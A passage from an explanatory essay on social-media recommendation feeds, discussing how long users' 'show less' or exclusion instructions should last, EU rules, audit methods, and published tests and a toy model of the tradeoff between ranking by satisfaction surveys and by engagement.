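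Requests for more of something can fade in a similar way. According to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026), a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. The nurse who ticked "languages" would see more Italian lessons for a while. If she kept skipping them for dashcam footage, the lessons would presumably disappear once the extra weight ran out.

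When users' behaviour conflicts with their stated wishes, it can be reasonable to rank by behaviour. People's circumstances change and they forget old instructions, so someone who asked for no baby videos at 25 may want them at 32 without remembering the setting. Some instructions also express an ambition more than a wish. If someone asks for Italian lessons but never watches them, filling the feed with more doesn't help.

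The case for letting an instruction override later viewing is that people often write one because their behaviour has produced recommendations they don't want. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self writes the instruction and the impulsive self may do the later watching. If that watching cancels the instruction, the platform is following impulse in the very situation the user was trying to guard against. Removals seem to deserve more protection than additions, since someone who excludes a topic by mistake can still search for it, whereas someone trying to stay away from gambling videos may be harmed by a single one.

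Trattner proposes making the strength and duration of each request explicit. Seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and a pause shouldn't end early because the user reads one related article. A "show less" request could still adapt to behaviour, as long as the user knows it will. Existing controls are often vaguer. TikTok states that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely, and Instagram's reset clears recommendations, but Instagram then starts learning from behaviour again.

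European law also doesn't specify how long a platform must follow a user's instruction. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

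Outsiders could check whether the controls work by excluding a topic on test accounts, watching a few related videos and recording whether the topic returns. Trattner suggests tests of this kind but cautions that they would show only whether a control works as described, not whether people are better off. Some smaller services let users check for themselves. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets people see how their own feed is ranked and change the ranking.

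### Whether satisfaction costs engagement

In the published tests, survey-based rankings could be used without losing engagement, but a company that expects a loss may hesitate to follow survey answers or instructions.

| Test | Length | Survey answers | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Over a month | Five-star +0.48%, one- and two-star −1.89% | Likes +0.53% |
| Meta | Not given | High +5.4%, low −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
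| EASQ, first setting | 7 days | Satisfied +0.93%, dissatisfied −0.65% | Watch time +0.56% |
| EASQ, second setting | 7 days | Satisfied +0.53%, dissatisfied −1.13% | Watch time +0.46% |

Simple arithmetic explains why a small correction needn't cost much. Suppose predicted engagement and predicted satisfaction are unrelated and normally distributed across 100 candidates, and the feed sorts by

engagement + w · satisfaction

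The table gives the average for the top video, in standard deviations above a typical candidate.

| Weight on satisfaction (w) | Engagement | Satisfaction | Loss of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 29% |

The first small increase in the weight on satisfaction gains a tenth of the available satisfaction and reduces engagement by half a per cent. Among videos with nearly the same predicted engagement, the feed can show the more satisfying one. Besbes and colleagues' model is similarly encouraging, with a large gain in utility for very little loss of engagement. Larger weights soon reduce engagement much more, though. The results from Google, Meta and Kuaishou don't show what would happen if a platform ranked mainly by satisfaction, because engagement still strongly influences their systems. Google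 multiplies satisfaction by engagement, Meta gives well-matched videos only a modest boost, and EASQ continues to train on behaviour.

Engagement always falls a little in this example, but it rose in the published tests, so the old rankings there must have produced less engagement than was possible. One likely reason for the rise is that survey answers also improve predictions of behaviour. A person who says a video doesn't match her interests will probably skip the next one like it, even if she watched this one to the end.

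Selection is another reason, because companies mostly publish the systems they deploy. Suppose a team tries ten corrections that all improve survey answers, but three raise watch time and seven lower it. If the company launches only those three and its engineers write papers about them, outsiders will read only about cases where satisfaction and engagement rose together. Kuaishou or Meta could settle much of the question of how often the two rise together by publishing the results of the corrections they rejected.

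A week is also too short to show whether users are better off. People may enjoy a change in their feed because it is new, and a team that measures seven-day lifetime in a seven-day test learns little about who will still be using the product next year. When Facebook removed quality signals from its ranking, use rose slightly at first but fell in the long run. A ranking that satisfied people could do the opposite, losing some watch time in the first week but keeping more users in the long run, and a company that decides after seven days would reject it.

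Finally, people in all four tests answered questions about individual videos or items, so the rise in favourable answers doesn't show whether they were glad of the extra time they spent watching.
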